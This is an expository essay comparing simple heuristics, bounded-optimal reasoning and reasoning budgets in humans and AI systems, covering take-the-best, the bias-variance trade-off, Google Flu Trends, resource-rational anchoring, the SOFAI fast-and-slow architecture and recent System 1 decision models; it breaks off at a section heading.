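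Hospitals across the United States used a commercial algorithm to choose patients for extra care. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined it in *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations* (2019). The algorithm predicted each patient's medical costs as a stand-in for how ill the patient was. Less money is spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the algorithm ranked Black patients too low everywhere it was used. Removing the bias would have raised the Black share of patients selected for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

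Kahneman answered this kind of objection by telling Frueh that people are biased too, but noise hides their bias. Suppose loan officers score women's applications 2 points lower on average than identical ones from men, on a 100-point scale, and their scores have a standard deviation of 20. An auditor would need about 800 scores for each sex before the gap was twice its standard error. With a fixed algorithm, the auditor can submit one file twice, changing only the sex, and see the difference for that file.

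A fix also spreads more easily among machines than among people. Marginal Revolution's *Erik Brynjolfsson interviews Daniel Kahneman* (2018) notes that what one robot learns, all of them learn, as with self-driving cars. Retraining thousands of loan officers is slow and may not work. Obermeyer's team worked with the company that made the hospital algorithm to change what the algorithm predicted, from cost alone to a mixture that included health, and reduced the bias by 84%.

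But Obermeyer's team could find the fault only because they looked for it and had medical records to compare with the costs. When the only available measure has the same flaw as the algorithm, testing the algorithm against it will not reveal the flaw. Kahneman gave the example of a system that predicts crime from arrests, where police have arrested some groups more readily than others. He also warned, in MIT IDE's account, that an algorithm trained to pick successful employees will rate women lower if the company holds women back, and that its predictions will be accurate. In that case, he said, the organisation has to change as well as the algorithm.

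## The case for simple rules over optimisation

Dawes's equations predicted well even when they gave every fact the same weight. Gerd Gigerenzer, who led a research group at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, built a theory of good decision-making on results like this. He argues that when conditions are uncertain and changing and there is little data to learn from, a rule that ignores some information can predict better than a method that uses all of it. If so, a designer might choose the simple rule even if collecting and processing the extra information took no effort.

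The usual defence of heuristics is only that they save effort in exchange for some accuracy. Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009), in *Homo Heuristicus*, attribute this view partly to a change in the word's meaning. AI researchers had thought of heuristics as a way to make computers smart, but after Kahneman and Tversky's experiments people came to associate them with mistakes. Gigerenzer and Brighton prefer examples such as a baseball fielder catching a high ball. The fielder watches the ball, runs at whatever speed keeps the angle of gaze constant, and so reaches the landing spot without estimating wind, spin or distance.

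The trick works only once the ball is high in the air, and Gigerenzer thinks every heuristic has limits of this sort. He calls a heuristic ecologically rational when it fits the environment where someone uses it. Todd and Gigerenzer (2000) therefore judge heuristics by how well they work in the real world, whether or not the judgments obey logic and probability theory. The Linda experiments used a different standard. Some variants of Gigerenzer's rules can rank options in a circle, the pattern that a money pump exploits.

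### Take-the-best

His best-known rule, take-the-best, decides which of two things is larger, or scores higher in some other respect. It checks facts one at a time, starting with the most reliable, and answers as soon as a fact favours one option. The measure of reliability is called validity:

validity = correct answers / pairs in which the fact favours one option

Gigerenzer's group tried the rule on the 83 German cities with more than 100,000 people, using nine yes-or-no facts about each. Here is how it compares Bochum and Wuppertal, as they were in the early 1990s:

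1. The most valid fact is being the national capital (100%). Neither city is, so the search continues.
2. The next is having been an exposition site (91%). Neither had.
3. The third is having a football team in the top division (87%). Bochum had one and Wuppertal did not, so the search stops and the answer is Bochum.

This is correct, since Bochum had about 396,000 people and Wuppertal 384,000. The rule doesn't use the other six facts. Four of the nine were true of each city, so someone who counted them would have had to guess. Take-the-best also picks Bochum over Duisburg, again because of the football team, but this is wrong, because Duisburg had 535,000 people.

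The rule is easy to use, but someone first has to work out the order in which to check the facts. Peter Juslin and Magnus Persson calculated that this takes 30,627 comparisons for the German cities. That is awkward for a theory of how people think, though a computer can do it in an instant.

A fast-and-frugal tree applies the same idea to sorting cases into categories. Lee Green and David Mehr designed one in the 1990s for a Michigan hospital, where doctors were sending most patients with suspected heart attacks to the coronary care unit, including many who did not need it. Doctors using the tree first check the patient's electrocardiogram for a particular change in the ST segment. If they find it, the patient goes to the unit. If not, they check whether chest pain is the main complaint, and if it isn't, the patient gets an ordinary bed. If it is, they send the patient to the unit if any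 one of a short list of other warning signs is present, and to an ordinary bed otherwise. On a small set of patients, the tree identified more of the heart attacks than the doctors had, with fewer needless admissions. Doctors could also use it from memory, whereas they had disliked an earlier aid that required a chart of probabilities and a calculator.

### Why ignoring information can help

Gigerenzer and Brighton explain such results with a formula from statistics:

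total error = bias² + variance + irreducible noise

If we fit the same method to many different samples of data, bias is the gap between its average prediction and the truth, and variance is how much its predictions change from sample to sample. Variance corresponds to what Kahneman calls noise in human judgment. The last term is randomness in the outcomes themselves, which no method can remove.

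Suppose a bakery has two branches. On an average Saturday one sells 104 loaves and the other 96, but the manager doesn't know this. Sales vary from week to week with a standard deviation of 20, and the manager has records of four Saturdays at each branch. Forecasting each branch's sales from its own average has no bias, but the variance is 20²/4, or 100. A simpler method is to use the average of all eight figures for both branches. That forecast averages 100 loaves, which is 4 off for either branch, so the squared bias is 16, but the variance is only 20²/8, or 50.

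| Forecast | Bias² | Variance | Irreducible noise | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each branch's own average | 0 | 100 | 400 | 500 |
| One average for both | 16 | 50 | 400 | 466 |

The biased rule is more accurate here because four Saturdays are too few to show a difference of eight loaves reliably. With 40 Saturdays, the variances fall to 10 and 5, and the separate averages are more accurate. The separate averages overtake the biased rule at about 13 Saturdays.

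Gigerenzer and Brighton give a similar example with temperatures. They generated 30 noisy readings at a time from a known cubic curve and fitted curves of varying complexity. A quadratic predicted better than a degree-ten polynomial, even though only the polynomial of degree ten can match the cubic's shape. The more flexible curve fitted the noise in the readings, which is called overfitting.

Take-the-best keeps its variance low by ignoring how the facts are related. When the researchers changed it to take those relations into account, its predictions of city populations worsened to about the level of the more complex methods. Its accuracy also depends on the environment. If the facts deserve weights of 4, 2 and 1, the first outweighs the other two together, so deciding on the first alone loses no accuracy. But in one artificial environment where take-the-best had no bias, it still predicted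 less well than the more elaborate version because it had higher variance.

### How the simple rules did in tests

Todd and Gigerenzer report average results for 20 data sets, on subjects ranging from house prices to mammals' sleep:

| Method | Facts used | Correct on the data used for fitting | Correct on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts in random order, stopping at the first that decides | 2.2 | 69% | 65% |
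| Take-the-best | 2.4 | 75% | 71% |
| Equal weights | 7.7 | 73% | 69% |
| Multiple regression | 7.7 | 77% | 68% |

Regression, which calculates the best weights for the data it has, came first on old cases and third on new ones. But the margin was small, and the tests gave every method only yes-or-no versions of the measurements, which removed detail that regression could have used. The amount of data matters too. On the house prices, take-the-best did better after 20 training comparisons, but regression did better after 100.

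Nick Chater and colleagues compared take-the-best with a small neural network and other learning methods on the German cities. Take-the-best matched or beat the others when training used up to 40% of the cities, and fell behind when it used more. Brighton objected that the test had included the training cities, which rewards overfitting. When he tested only on cities not used in training, take-the-best was ahead at every sample size.

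The best-known example from finance is dividing money among investments. The textbook method, mean-variance optimisation, looks for the best trade-off between expected return and risk. For 50 assets, it needs 1,325 estimates: an average return and a variance for each asset, and a covariance for every pair. The simple rule, known as 1/N, puts the same amount into each. In *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification*, DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2009) compared 1/N with 14 optimising models on seven data sets and found that none was consistently better. Using figures typical of the US stock market, they calculated that the textbook method would need about 3,000 months of data to beat equal shares with 25 assets, and about 6,000 months with 50.

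Gigerenzer uses the second figure to advise waiting until about the year 2500 before optimising. Collins, in *The 1/N portfolio versus the optimal strategy*, warns that the research is less clear-cut than this advice suggests. Optimised portfolios have beaten an equal split in some markets, including China's when the investor could not bet on prices falling. Yuan and Zhou, in *Why Naive 1/N Diversification Is Not So Naive*, show that combining an equal split with an estimated portfolio can beat an equal split alone when there are few assets.

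The flu example is closer to modern AI. Google Flu Trends used search queries to estimate the share of US doctor visits that were for flu. Its engineers chose 45 search variables from 50 million queries, and the model fitted past data very well. It then missed the swine flu outbreak of 2009. Google enlarged it to about 160 variables, and its estimates were then too high in 100 of 108 weeks. Google closed it in 2015.

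*Transparent modeling of influenza incidence* (Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues, 2022) compared Google Flu Trends with a rule that predicts that the share of doctor visits related to flu will be the same this week as last week. Between 2007 and 2015, the rule was off by 0.20 percentage points on average and Google by 0.38, measured against the health authorities' final figures. Against the figures first published, the errors were 0.27 and 0.42. The rule adapted within a week to the out-of-season swine flu outbreak, whereas Google's model was fitted to data from years in which flu came in winter. News reports may also have distorted Google's predictions by leading healthy people to search for symptoms.

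This is good evidence against that particular model, but weaker evidence for simplicity. The recency rule used last week's official figure, which Google's model did not. A regression on the same figure, with two adjustable numbers, did about as well as the rule. On the first published data it did slightly better, with an error of 0.24. David Lazer and colleagues had found in 2014 that official figures and Google's estimates together predicted better than either alone. In their commentary *On big data models for infectious disease forecasting*, Ben Taieb and Taylor suggested that models trained on many data sets at once might beat simple rules even in changing conditions. In their *Reply to commentaries* (2022), Katsikopoulos and colleagues agreed that this was worth testing. They also tried adding part of the latest trend to the recency rule, which improved it only slightly.

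### The dispute with Kahneman and Tversky

The two sides argued most directly in *Psychological Review* in 1996. Kahneman and Tversky's *On the Reality of Cognitive Illusions* answered Gigerenzer's earlier criticisms, and Gigerenzer replied in *On Narrow Norms and Vague Heuristics*.

The narrow norms were rules of probability that the experimenters applied without regard to what a problem was about. Some statisticians hold that probability describes only how often something happens in the long run. On that view, no probability that Linda is a bank teller is correct, so people's answers about it break no rule. Kahneman and Tversky replied that people have to judge single cases all the time, such as whether a patient will recover. Their argument is stronger, because people who bet on the longer sequence of die rolls reduced their chance of winning $25, however "probability" is defined.

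Gigerenzer's complaint about vagueness is stronger. He said that a word like "representativeness" does not specify any steps, so people can use it to explain almost any result afterwards. Take-the-best gives a definite answer for each pair of cities, and a programmer can build it. Kahneman and Tversky answered that experimenters can measure representativeness separately, as they had done when one group ranked statements about Linda by resemblance and another ranked them by probability. Separate measurement makes the idea testable, but it does not provide the steps needed to build a machine that works that way.

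Gigerenzer also disagreed with Kahneman and Tversky about how stable the errors are. He and Ulrich Hoffrage had reported in 1995 that people reason much better with natural frequencies, which are plain counts of cases. The answer to the Harvard disease problem is almost obvious when the problem is stated as one true case and about 50 false alarms. Across 15 such problems, using natural frequencies raised the share of correct answers from 16% to 46%. Kahneman and Tversky pointed out that they had found in 1983 that frequencies reduce errors, and said they had never claimed that errors couldn't be reduced.

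Later work supports a smaller effect. In 2017, Michelle McDowell and Perke Jacobs pooled 20 years of experiments and found that natural frequencies raised the share of correct answers from about 4% to 24%. Kahneman and Ralph Hertwig, a colleague of Gigerenzer, ran joint experiments on the Linda problem, with Barbara Mellers as referee. They published the results in 2001 but still disagreed about how to interpret them.

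### Heuristics as very strong assumptions

Parpart, Jones and Love, in *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors* (2018), accept that simple rules can beat regression but deny that ignoring information is ever the best policy. They start from ridge regression, which chooses weights to minimise:

squared error on the training data + θ × (sum of the squared weights)

When θ is zero, this is ordinary regression. A larger θ pulls the weights towards zero, which is equivalent to a Bayesian reasoner starting with a stronger belief that they are small. Parpart and colleagues also assume, as Dawes did, that the direction of each fact's effect is known. As θ grows without limit, the data no longer affect the weights, which become tiny but equal. Only their relative size affects a choice between two options, so the method then counts the facts for and against. A second model, with a prior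 belief that the facts are unrelated, becomes take-the-best in the same way.

Most real problems lie between these extremes. On the same 20 data sets that Gigerenzer's group used, a belief of intermediate strength did best every time. The bakery example shows why, since moving a quarter of the way from the joint average towards each branch's own average gives an error, excluding irreducible noise, of about 62, compared with 66 for the joint average and 100 for the separate averages.

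This refutes the strong claim that throwing information away is better than using it properly. Gigerenzer can still reply that, in practice, someone has to know to move a quarter of the way. Parpart and colleagues showed that a good intermediate setting existed for each data set, but a forecaster with ten cases might not find it. A simple rule can be a sensible choice when nobody knows how strong the starting belief should be. *The ABC of heuristics* (2026) also treats heuristics as a form of Bayesian inference, one that uses simple counts in place of the full data. Its model matched people's judgments about cause and effect at least as well as standard Bayesian models.

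### What follows for design

Katsikopoulos and colleagues expect complex algorithms to do best in stable conditions, as in chess or face recognition, and simple rules to do best where things change unexpectedly. Since they wrote, the range of tasks that suit complex algorithms has grown, and language models with billions of parameters now handle writing and programming tasks that have no fixed rules. Mikhail Belkin and colleagues had already shown in 2019 that as a network grows very large, its errors on new cases can rise and then fall again, an exception to the usual pattern in which more flexibility eventually means worse predictions.

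Where data are scarce and conditions shift, a designer should at least test a simple rule before building a complex one. If the two are about equally accurate, the simple rule has the advantage of being easier to inspect. A doctor can see which question in a decision tree led to a patient's admission to the coronary unit, and object if the answer was wrong. Natural frequencies also help, since a machine can calculate with Bayes' rule and report the result to users as counts.

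The success of simple rules is not a reason to copy human error as such. The bias that helped the bakery was a deliberate simplification that reduced the total error. Nobody chose people's cognitive biases for that purpose, and they may or may not improve predictions. The recency rule ignores everything before last week, much as people neglect base rates. This worked for flu because last week's figure already reflected the current outbreak, but in the cab problem, neglecting base rates leads people to blame the less likely company.

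## The case for rationality within limits of time and computation

Gigerenzer's rules can outperform methods that use more information, even when getting that information takes no time or effort. In practice, using more information nearly always takes time and electricity, and the world may change before the program finishes. Other researchers therefore keep expected utility as the goal but count the time and resources spent on thinking as part of the result. On their view, a shortcut is rational when the time and resources it saves outweigh any loss in the quality of the decision. Whether they do depends on the person or machine doing the thinking.

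### From Simon to bounded optimality

Herbert Simon, an economist who also helped to found AI, complained in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) that economists credited people with more knowledge and computing power than anyone has. A person selling a house can't list every offer that might arrive, but can set an acceptable price, take the first offer that meets it, and lower the price if none does. Simon called this satisficing, and he called the wider idea bounded rationality. He later compared the structure of the environment and the decision-maker's computing power to the two blades of a pair of scissors, which shape behaviour together. Gigerenzer has mostly studied the environment.

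The rule of settling for "good enough" doesn't specify what price the seller should set. The statistician I. J. Good proposed maximising expected utility after deducting the time and effort spent thinking. Simon distrusted this approach because weighing that time and effort is another hard calculation, and it seems to require a further calculation about whether to do it.

Eric Horvitz brought the idea into AI in the late 1980s, with emergency medicine as a main example. A program that finds the ideal treatment an hour after the patient has died is useless, so he wanted programs whose answers improve steadily and which a doctor can interrupt at any point. He called the goal bounded optimality. Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian gave it a precise definition in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995):

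best program = the program l, among those that machine M can run, with the highest V(l, M, E)

V is the expected utility when machine M runs program l in the environments E. The definition ranks whole programs by V, not by whether each decision is the best one available. A bounded-optimal program will make choices that an ideal reasoner would reject, but no other program for the same machine does better on average.

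This also deals with Simon's worry about endless calculation, because the designer searches for the program in advance and the machine just runs it. Because that search may be very hard, Russell and Subramanian also defined a looser standard, under which a program qualifies if it would match the best program for the original machine when run on a machine faster by some fixed factor. They illustrated the theory with a mail-sorting machine that has to read each address before the next letter arrives.

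The psychologists Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths applied the same reasoning to people in *Resource-Rational Analysis* (2020). In simplified form, their objective is:

best procedure = the procedure h that maximises E[utility of the result of h] − E[cost of running h]

E is the expected value, and h ranges over the procedures the person or machine can carry out. The cost can include time, energy and the other things a mind could have been doing.

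Take a delivery van with ten stops, which it can visit in 3,628,800 different orders. The van's computer is slow, and the driver waits while it plans. The figures are invented, in minutes:

| Procedure | Planning | Driving | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always go to the nearest remaining stop | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| Start from that route and fix the obvious detours | 2 | 52 | 54 |
| Compare every possible order | 30 | 50 | 80 |

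The ideal reasoner, who needs no time to compute, would take the 50-minute route. On this computer, the resource-rational choice is to fix the detours. With the same stops and roads, a computer a thousand times as fast would compare every order in about two seconds and should do so.

### What more thinking is worth

A program can also make this comparison while it runs, by estimating whether the next computation is worth the time it would take. Russell and Eric Wefald worked out the method around 1990 and used it to choose which lines of play a game program should examine.

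Suppose a decision-maker has a good option in hand, and there is a 30% chance that more thought will turn up one worth 20 more. If it doesn't, the original option is still there. The expected gain is

0.30 × 20 + 0.70 × 0 = 6

If the delay reduces the payoff by 4, thinking still yields a net gain of 2, so the decision-maker should think. If the delay reduces it by 10, thinking yields a net loss of 4, so it is better to act now. Thinking has value here only because it might change the choice, so someone who would choose the same option whatever the analysis showed gains nothing from it.

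A program that looks only one step ahead can stop thinking too soon. Suppose it would find the better option only after two rounds of thought, each costing 2. The first round alone gains nothing, so a program that checks one round at a time stops immediately, even though both rounds together cost 4 and are worth 6. A program can look further ahead, but this takes more computation, and in most real problems it has to use a rough estimate based on past cases. It also needs a source for the 30% figure.

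### Anchoring as a place to stop

Lieder, Griffiths and two colleagues used this approach in 2018 to explain anchoring. In their model, a person starts from the number they have just seen and adjusts it, and each adjustment improves the estimate less than the one before.

Suppose the right answer is 100 and a person starts from 0. Each round of adjustment halves the remaining error but takes time that counts as much as 5 units of error.

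| Round | Estimate | Error removed | Error left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 2 | 75 | 25 | 25 |
| 3 | 87.5 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| 4 | 93.75 | 6.25 | 6.25 |
| 5 | 96.9 | 3.1 | 3.1 |

A round is worth doing only if it removes more than 5 units of error. The fourth round removes 6.25 and the fifth would remove only 3.1, so the best policy is to stop after the fourth, at 93.75. Someone who started from 200 would stop at 106.25. Both people know the same things and stop at the right moment, yet their estimates lean toward their starting points.

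In the actual model, people can't see how far their estimate is from the right answer, so they can't correct for a low starting point by adding 6 at the end. Each adjustment is a random step to a nearby value, which the person tends to keep if it seems more plausible, so they don't know which way they are still off.

If this is right, anchoring should increase when time matters more and decrease when accuracy matters more. Lieder's group tested both predictions with estimation tasks in which they set the penalties for time and for error separately. People adjusted less when the time penalty was higher and more when the error penalty was higher, whether they had produced the starting number themselves or been given it. The account is less convincing about why people start from the numbers they do, since someone shown an absurd height for Everest could ignore it and start from their own guess.

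### Can any behaviour be called optimal?

Critics say this kind of explanation can't be proved wrong. In the example above, stopping at 75 is optimal if the penalty for each round is between 12.5 and 25, stopping at 50 is optimal if it is between 25 and 50, and never moving from 0 is optimal if it is above 50. A researcher who sees only where people stop can always find a penalty that justifies it. The researcher also chooses which procedures count as available, and can leave out any that would make people look foolish.

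The reply is that the cost has to come from somewhere other than the behaviour it is meant to explain. Suppose an experimenter sees someone stop at 75 and then doubles the penalty for errors. For any cost between 12.5 and 25 that the person might have, the theory now predicts exactly one more round and an estimate of 87.5. If the person still answers 75, the theory is wrong about them. The anchoring experiments were tests of this kind because the experimenters set the costs.

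That answers the charge that the theory is empty, but much of the evidence shows only that people shift in the right direction. Someone who thinks much too little would also do that if they thought slightly more when offered money. So it is fair to call a particular behaviour "resource-rational" only after somebody has measured the time and effort that thinking takes and checked that people do the right amount of it.

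Engineers have an advantage over psychologists because they can measure the time and money that computation takes instead of having to infer them. They are usually less sure how much the extra computation will improve the answer.

### SOFAI

Francesca Rossi of IBM and a group of colleagues have built a system around this sum. It is called SOFAI, for "slow and fast AI", and Kahneman's book inspired it. Bergamaschi Ganapini, Campbell and colleagues (2021), in *Thinking Fast and Slow in AI*, set out the design. A fast solver answers from past experience. A slow solver reasons about the problem in front of it and usually takes longer. A third part, the metacognitive module, looks at the fast solver's answer and decides whether to run the slow one. (Metacognition is thinking about one's own thinking.)

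The fast solver always runs first. The module then calls the slow solver only if the expected extra reward is greater than the penalty for running it. In the 2021 version, the module multiplied the expected reward of the fast solver's proposal by that solver's confidence. A move expected to earn 10, proposed with 60% confidence, therefore counted as 6. If the slow solver was expected to earn 9 and the penalty for running it was 2, the module would call it, because the gain of 3 was greater than the penalty.

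The fullest account of the procedure comes from Bergamaschi Ganapini, Campbell and colleagues, in *Fast, slow, and metacognitive thinking in AI* (2025), who used SOFAI to find paths across a grid. For each move it works like this:

1. The fast solver proposes a move and reports its confidence.
2. The module sets its trust in the fast solver to the lower of two numbers, the reported confidence and the share of the solver's past moves that broke no rule of the grid.
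3. If trust is above a threshold, called risk aversion, and the path so far is about as good as usual for this square, the module accepts the move.
4. Otherwise it divides the time the slow solver should need by the time left. If the result is more than 1, there isn't time, and it accepts the fast move.
5. If there is time, it runs the slow solver when the expected gain in reward is at least as large as that fraction.

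Suppose the slow solver needs 20 milliseconds and 100 remain. It would use 0.2 of the remaining time (step 5), so an expected gain of 0.3, on a scale that makes rewards comparable with time used, is enough to justify running it. If only 40 milliseconds remain, the fraction rises to 0.5, and the module keeps the fast solver's move. The module also occasionally picks a solver at random to keep learning about both.

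Between problems, the module reviews its choices. After every 25 paths, it replays the most recent fifth of its recorded paths with only the slow solver, starting each replay where the fast solver made its first move. If the replays turn out better than the original paths, the module lowers the threshold in step 5. This comparison is a practical substitute for the true value of more thinking.

### How SOFAI did on the grid

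The researchers generated ten grids, each with 18 penalised squares and four penalised directions of movement. SOFAI had to reach a goal whose position it did not know. Each step cost 4 points, each broken rule cost 50, and reaching the goal earned 10. One move in ten went astray. These are averages over 500 paths on each grid, for a fast solver that always picks the move with the best record:

| | Steps | Points | Milliseconds |
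|---|---|---|---|
| Fast solver alone | 21.6 | −622 | 26 |
| Slow solver alone | 11.5 | −208 | 236 |
| SOFAI | 16.3 | −156 | 100 |

SOFAI scored more points than either solver and took less than half as long as the slow solver. But the fast solver was quicker than SOFAI, and the slow solver found shorter paths. Fabiano, Ganapini and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking Fast and Slow in Human and Machine Intelligence*, report the same figures but wrongly write that SOFAI beat both solvers on every measure.

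SOFAI did even better with a fast solver that moved at random a quarter of the time. It averaged 9.4 steps, −122 points and 70 milliseconds, beating the slow solver on all three. A solver that always repeats its best-known move can get stuck in a loop, and some random moves get it out. With a fast solver that moved entirely at random, SOFAI mostly used the slow one and did about as well as the slow one alone.

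Two of the patterns look like human learning and caution. With the fast solver in the table, SOFAI switched between solvers for about the first 150 paths, then used the fast one for most moves. With the partly random fast solver, raising risk aversion from its minimum to its maximum increased the slow solver's share of moves from 22% to 34% and reduced broken rules from 1.75 to 0.94 per path.

The advantage over the slow solver varies with the set-up. In further runs with three penalised directions instead of four, the slow solver alone averaged −40 points. Versions of SOFAI with the partly random fast solver averaged between −137 and −96, doing better the more they used the slow solver. Versions with the fast solver that never moved at random roughly matched the slow solver's score in a fifth of the time or less. The comparison also favours the slow solver in one way, because it used scores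 that a learning program had produced by practising on the same grids beforehand, and the times in the table include only the time spent making a path.

### How SOFAI did at planning

Fabiano and colleagues also tried SOFAI on planning puzzles, such as stacking blocks in a given order. The fast solver was Plansformer, a small language model trained on plans. The slow solver was one of two conventional planning programs, FastDownward or LPG. Here the module can simulate the fast solver's plan to see whether it reaches the goal, so it doesn't have to guess how good the plan is. If the plan fails and the module estimates from similar puzzles that there is time, it runs the slow planner. The test used 600 puzzles of six kinds, and each planner had 60 seconds per puzzle.

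| | Seconds | Correct plans | Shortest possible plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plansformer | 2.2 | 71% | 68% |
| FastDownward | 17.1 | 76% | 76% |
| LPG | 0.7 | 100% | 46% |
| SOFAI with FastDownward | 8.7 | 84% | 81% |
| SOFAI with LPG | 2.4 | 100% | 76% |

SOFAI's combination of Plansformer with FastDownward is the clearest success. FastDownward either finds a shortest plan or runs out of time, and Plansformer solved many of the puzzles that FastDownward didn't finish. Plansformer alone solved 68% of the block-stacking puzzles, FastDownward alone solved 51%, and SOFAI solved 83%.

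With LPG the result is odder, because the "slow" planner was more than three times as fast as the "fast" one and solved every problem. LPG alone would have been the better choice for anyone who only needed a working plan. SOFAI helped by keeping Plansformer's plan whenever it was valid, since those plans were usually shorter. So the gain came from combining two programs with different strengths and a reliable check that takes little compute, and had little to do with one of them being fast.

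### Reasoning budgets in current models

The same choice about how much to compute now arises with every request to a commercial language model. Customers pay for a reasoning model's intermediate steps by the token (a word or part of a word). Application developers can usually set the model's level of effort, and the model adjusts the amount to the task.

In its guide for developers, OpenAI lists seven levels of reasoning effort, from "none" to "max", though each model supports only some. At any given level, its models use fewer tokens on simple tasks than on complex ones. Developers can't turn reasoning off entirely in GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, which don't accept "none".

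Anthropic's *Steering thinking* describes a similar arrangement for Claude. For each request, the model first decides whether to reason at all. At low effort, it skips reasoning on simple tasks. At the default level, "high", it almost always reasons, and at "max" it always does, with no limit on depth. Users can also ask it to think hard. According to AWS, Amazon's cloud business, Claude Opus 4.5 and its contemporaries needed a fixed budget of thinking tokens, while some newer models accept only this adaptive method.

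The effort setting works somewhat like the penalty for each round of adjustment in the anchoring example. The developer knows whether a customer is waiting on the phone and how serious a mistake would be, and can use the setting to convey some of that to the model. The model can better estimate how hard the question is. But neither company says that its models calculate the expected gain from more reasoning and compare it with the resources required, as SOFAI does. The models have learned when to reason, and Anthropic calls effort "soft guidance", with no guaranteed number of tokens. It advises developers to measure quality, delay and token use on a sample of real requests.

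Horvitz wanted a usable answer to be available at every moment, which these models also fail to provide. A developer can set a hard limit on total tokens, but OpenAI warns that a model may reach the limit while still reasoning, in which case the customer pays and gets no answer. OpenAI suggests leaving room for at least 25,000 tokens when starting out.

More reasoning doesn't always improve decisions, even if we ignore the time and computation it takes. In *System1-Arena*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave four open models a large set of decisions with different limits on reasoning. One model got 69.7% correct without reasoning, but only 56.3% with a limit of 128 tokens. All four improved with larger limits. A little reasoning can therefore be worse than none even when a lot would help, which is again the problem with looking only one step ahead.

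Longer reasoning can also make a model too sure of itself. With a limit of 2,048 tokens, Qwen3.8-27B went from 70.2% correct to 75.6%, but its average confidence in its answers went from 81.4% to 97.4%. The gap between confidence and accuracy about doubled, from 11 points to 22. That matters for any design like SOFAI, where a module relies on the solver's confidence to decide whether to look further. (Whether longer reasoning removes biases like people's is a separate question.)

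### Fast decision models

Some developers have instead built models that don't write anything. On 15 September 2026, TypeSafe AI released Jev, which it presented as a "System One" model. A program sends Jev a description of a situation and a question with a fixed set of answers, such as whether an email is a phishing attempt. Jev returns a probability for each answer. Other developers soon released similar models.

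Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, defines a System 1 model as one that outputs a label, a score or a probability directly, without composing text to express it. A model can meet this definition even if it is slow or inaccurate. The definition also covers much older programs, including spam filters and the rankers behind search engines.

Chen and colleagues compared 30 models on up to 85,305 questions. The results below are for the questions that didn't involve a series of actions. The Brier score adds up the squared gaps between the probabilities and what was true, so 0 is perfect and 2 is the worst possible.

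| Model | How it answers | Correct | Brier score | Typical seconds | Cost per 1,000 requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | Probabilities only | 72.6% | 0.349 | 0.32 | $0.05 |
| GPT-6 Luna through OpenAI's Decisions API | Probabilities only | 68.6% | 0.424 | 0.14 | $0.11 |
| GPT-6 Luna | Short written answer | 71.2% | 0.461 | 1.28 | $0.14 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Reasons, then writes | 81.1% | 0.232 | 2.29 | $10.38 |

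We can now redo the earlier sum with real figures. Per thousand requests, Opus 5.5 gets about 85 more right than Jev and costs about $10.33 more, or 12 cents for each extra correct answer. If a correct answer is worth less than that, as it may be when sorting newsletters, Jev is the better choice. A correct medical referral is plainly worth more. The sum leaves out the delay, and it uses averages, though the gap varies by task. In forecasting, Jev got 44.1% right and Opus 5.5 got 61.6%, so the extra thinking was better value there.

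A developer can let a cheap model answer when its confidence is high and send the remaining cases to a stronger model, which can work better than using one model for everything. Tang and Zheng (2026), in *Typed Decision Models*, found this arrangement repeatedly in their review of 28 papers that appeared within nine days of Jev's release. In one of those papers, a combination scored 92.5 at judging answers, against 93.1 for the stronger model alone, at 57% of the price. The arrangement helps only if the two models make different mistakes. In another study, language models judged the cases where Jev had been most confidently wrong, and 96% of their verdicts repeated its error.

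Tang and Zheng found large savings in time and money but no good evidence that the format itself makes a model more accurate. They also found that some reports of equal accuracy came from tests so easy that nearly every strong model got full marks.

Accuracy on single decisions is also a poor guide to performance on longer tasks. In Chen and colleagues' tests of agents, which are models that take a series of actions, Jev and Qwen3.5-9B, an ordinary language model, both chose the right step 67.8% of the time. But Jev completed 17.4% of whole tasks, while Qwen3.5-9B completed 5.7%. The best model, Gemma-4-31B, chose the right step 71.3% of the time and completed 32.9% of tasks. One likely reason is that a wrong step changes every situation that follows. In some of the tests, such as driving, the situation also kept changing while the model worked, so an answer could come too late.

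### How far the comparison with people goes

Researchers apply the labels System 1 and System 2 to AI inconsistently. Rossi's group treats a language model as a fast (System 1) solver because it answers from what it learned in training. Roitman calls language models System 2 machines because they write their answers one token at a time. Other researchers use the two labels for short and long reasoning by a single model. Roitman says he means the terms only as an analogy, and he cites psychologists who doubt that even people have two distinct systems.

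A reasoning model uses the same network for short and long answers. Anthropic describes its effort setting as a trade between thoroughness and tokens "all with a single model". The two GPT-6 Luna rows in the table above also come from one model answering in two ways. People may or may not use a different kind of thinking for mental long division than for recognising a face, but a language model that writes 2,000 tokens before answering runs the same network more times than it would to write 20.

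SOFAI does have separate parts, and its designers say they are imitating how the two kinds of human thinking divide the work and don't intend to copy the brain. That division doesn't require any human bias. The fast solver goes round in circles on the grid because of a fault in its own design, which is unlike anything in Kahneman and Tversky's experiments. Only the slow solver copies human choice, including its irrational patterns. It uses a psychological model in which attention moves back and forth between the good and bad points of each option until one option comes out ahead.

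Resource rationality gives a reason to expect machines to err differently from people. Griffiths argued in *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (2020) that much of human thinking reflects short lives, small brains and slow communication, and that computers have different limits. In the anchoring example, a person for whom each round of adjustment counted as much as 5 units of error stopped after four rounds, with an error of 6.25. A machine that adjusts in the same way, but for which each round counts a thousandth as much, should stop after 14 rounds, with an error of about 0.006.

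## The case for machines that act, and err, like people

Some researchers want machines to have human biases, or at least to take account of them, even though a machine with cheap computing time should usually think for longer than a person would and make fewer mistakes. *BIASeD* (Gulati, Lozano and colleagues, 2022) argues that people and machines will work together better if AI systems "model, understand and possibly replicate human cognitive biases".

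People often confuse modelling a bias with replicating it. In the Harvard disease problem, many doctors overlooked how rare the disease was. A diagnostic program that also overlooked this would replicate their error. Another program might calculate the right answer, predict that the doctor will overlook the disease's rarity, and point out that about 50 of every 51 positive results are false alarms. That program models the error so that it can work with the doctor, and it has to be better at probability than the doctor is.

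### Programs with built-in biases

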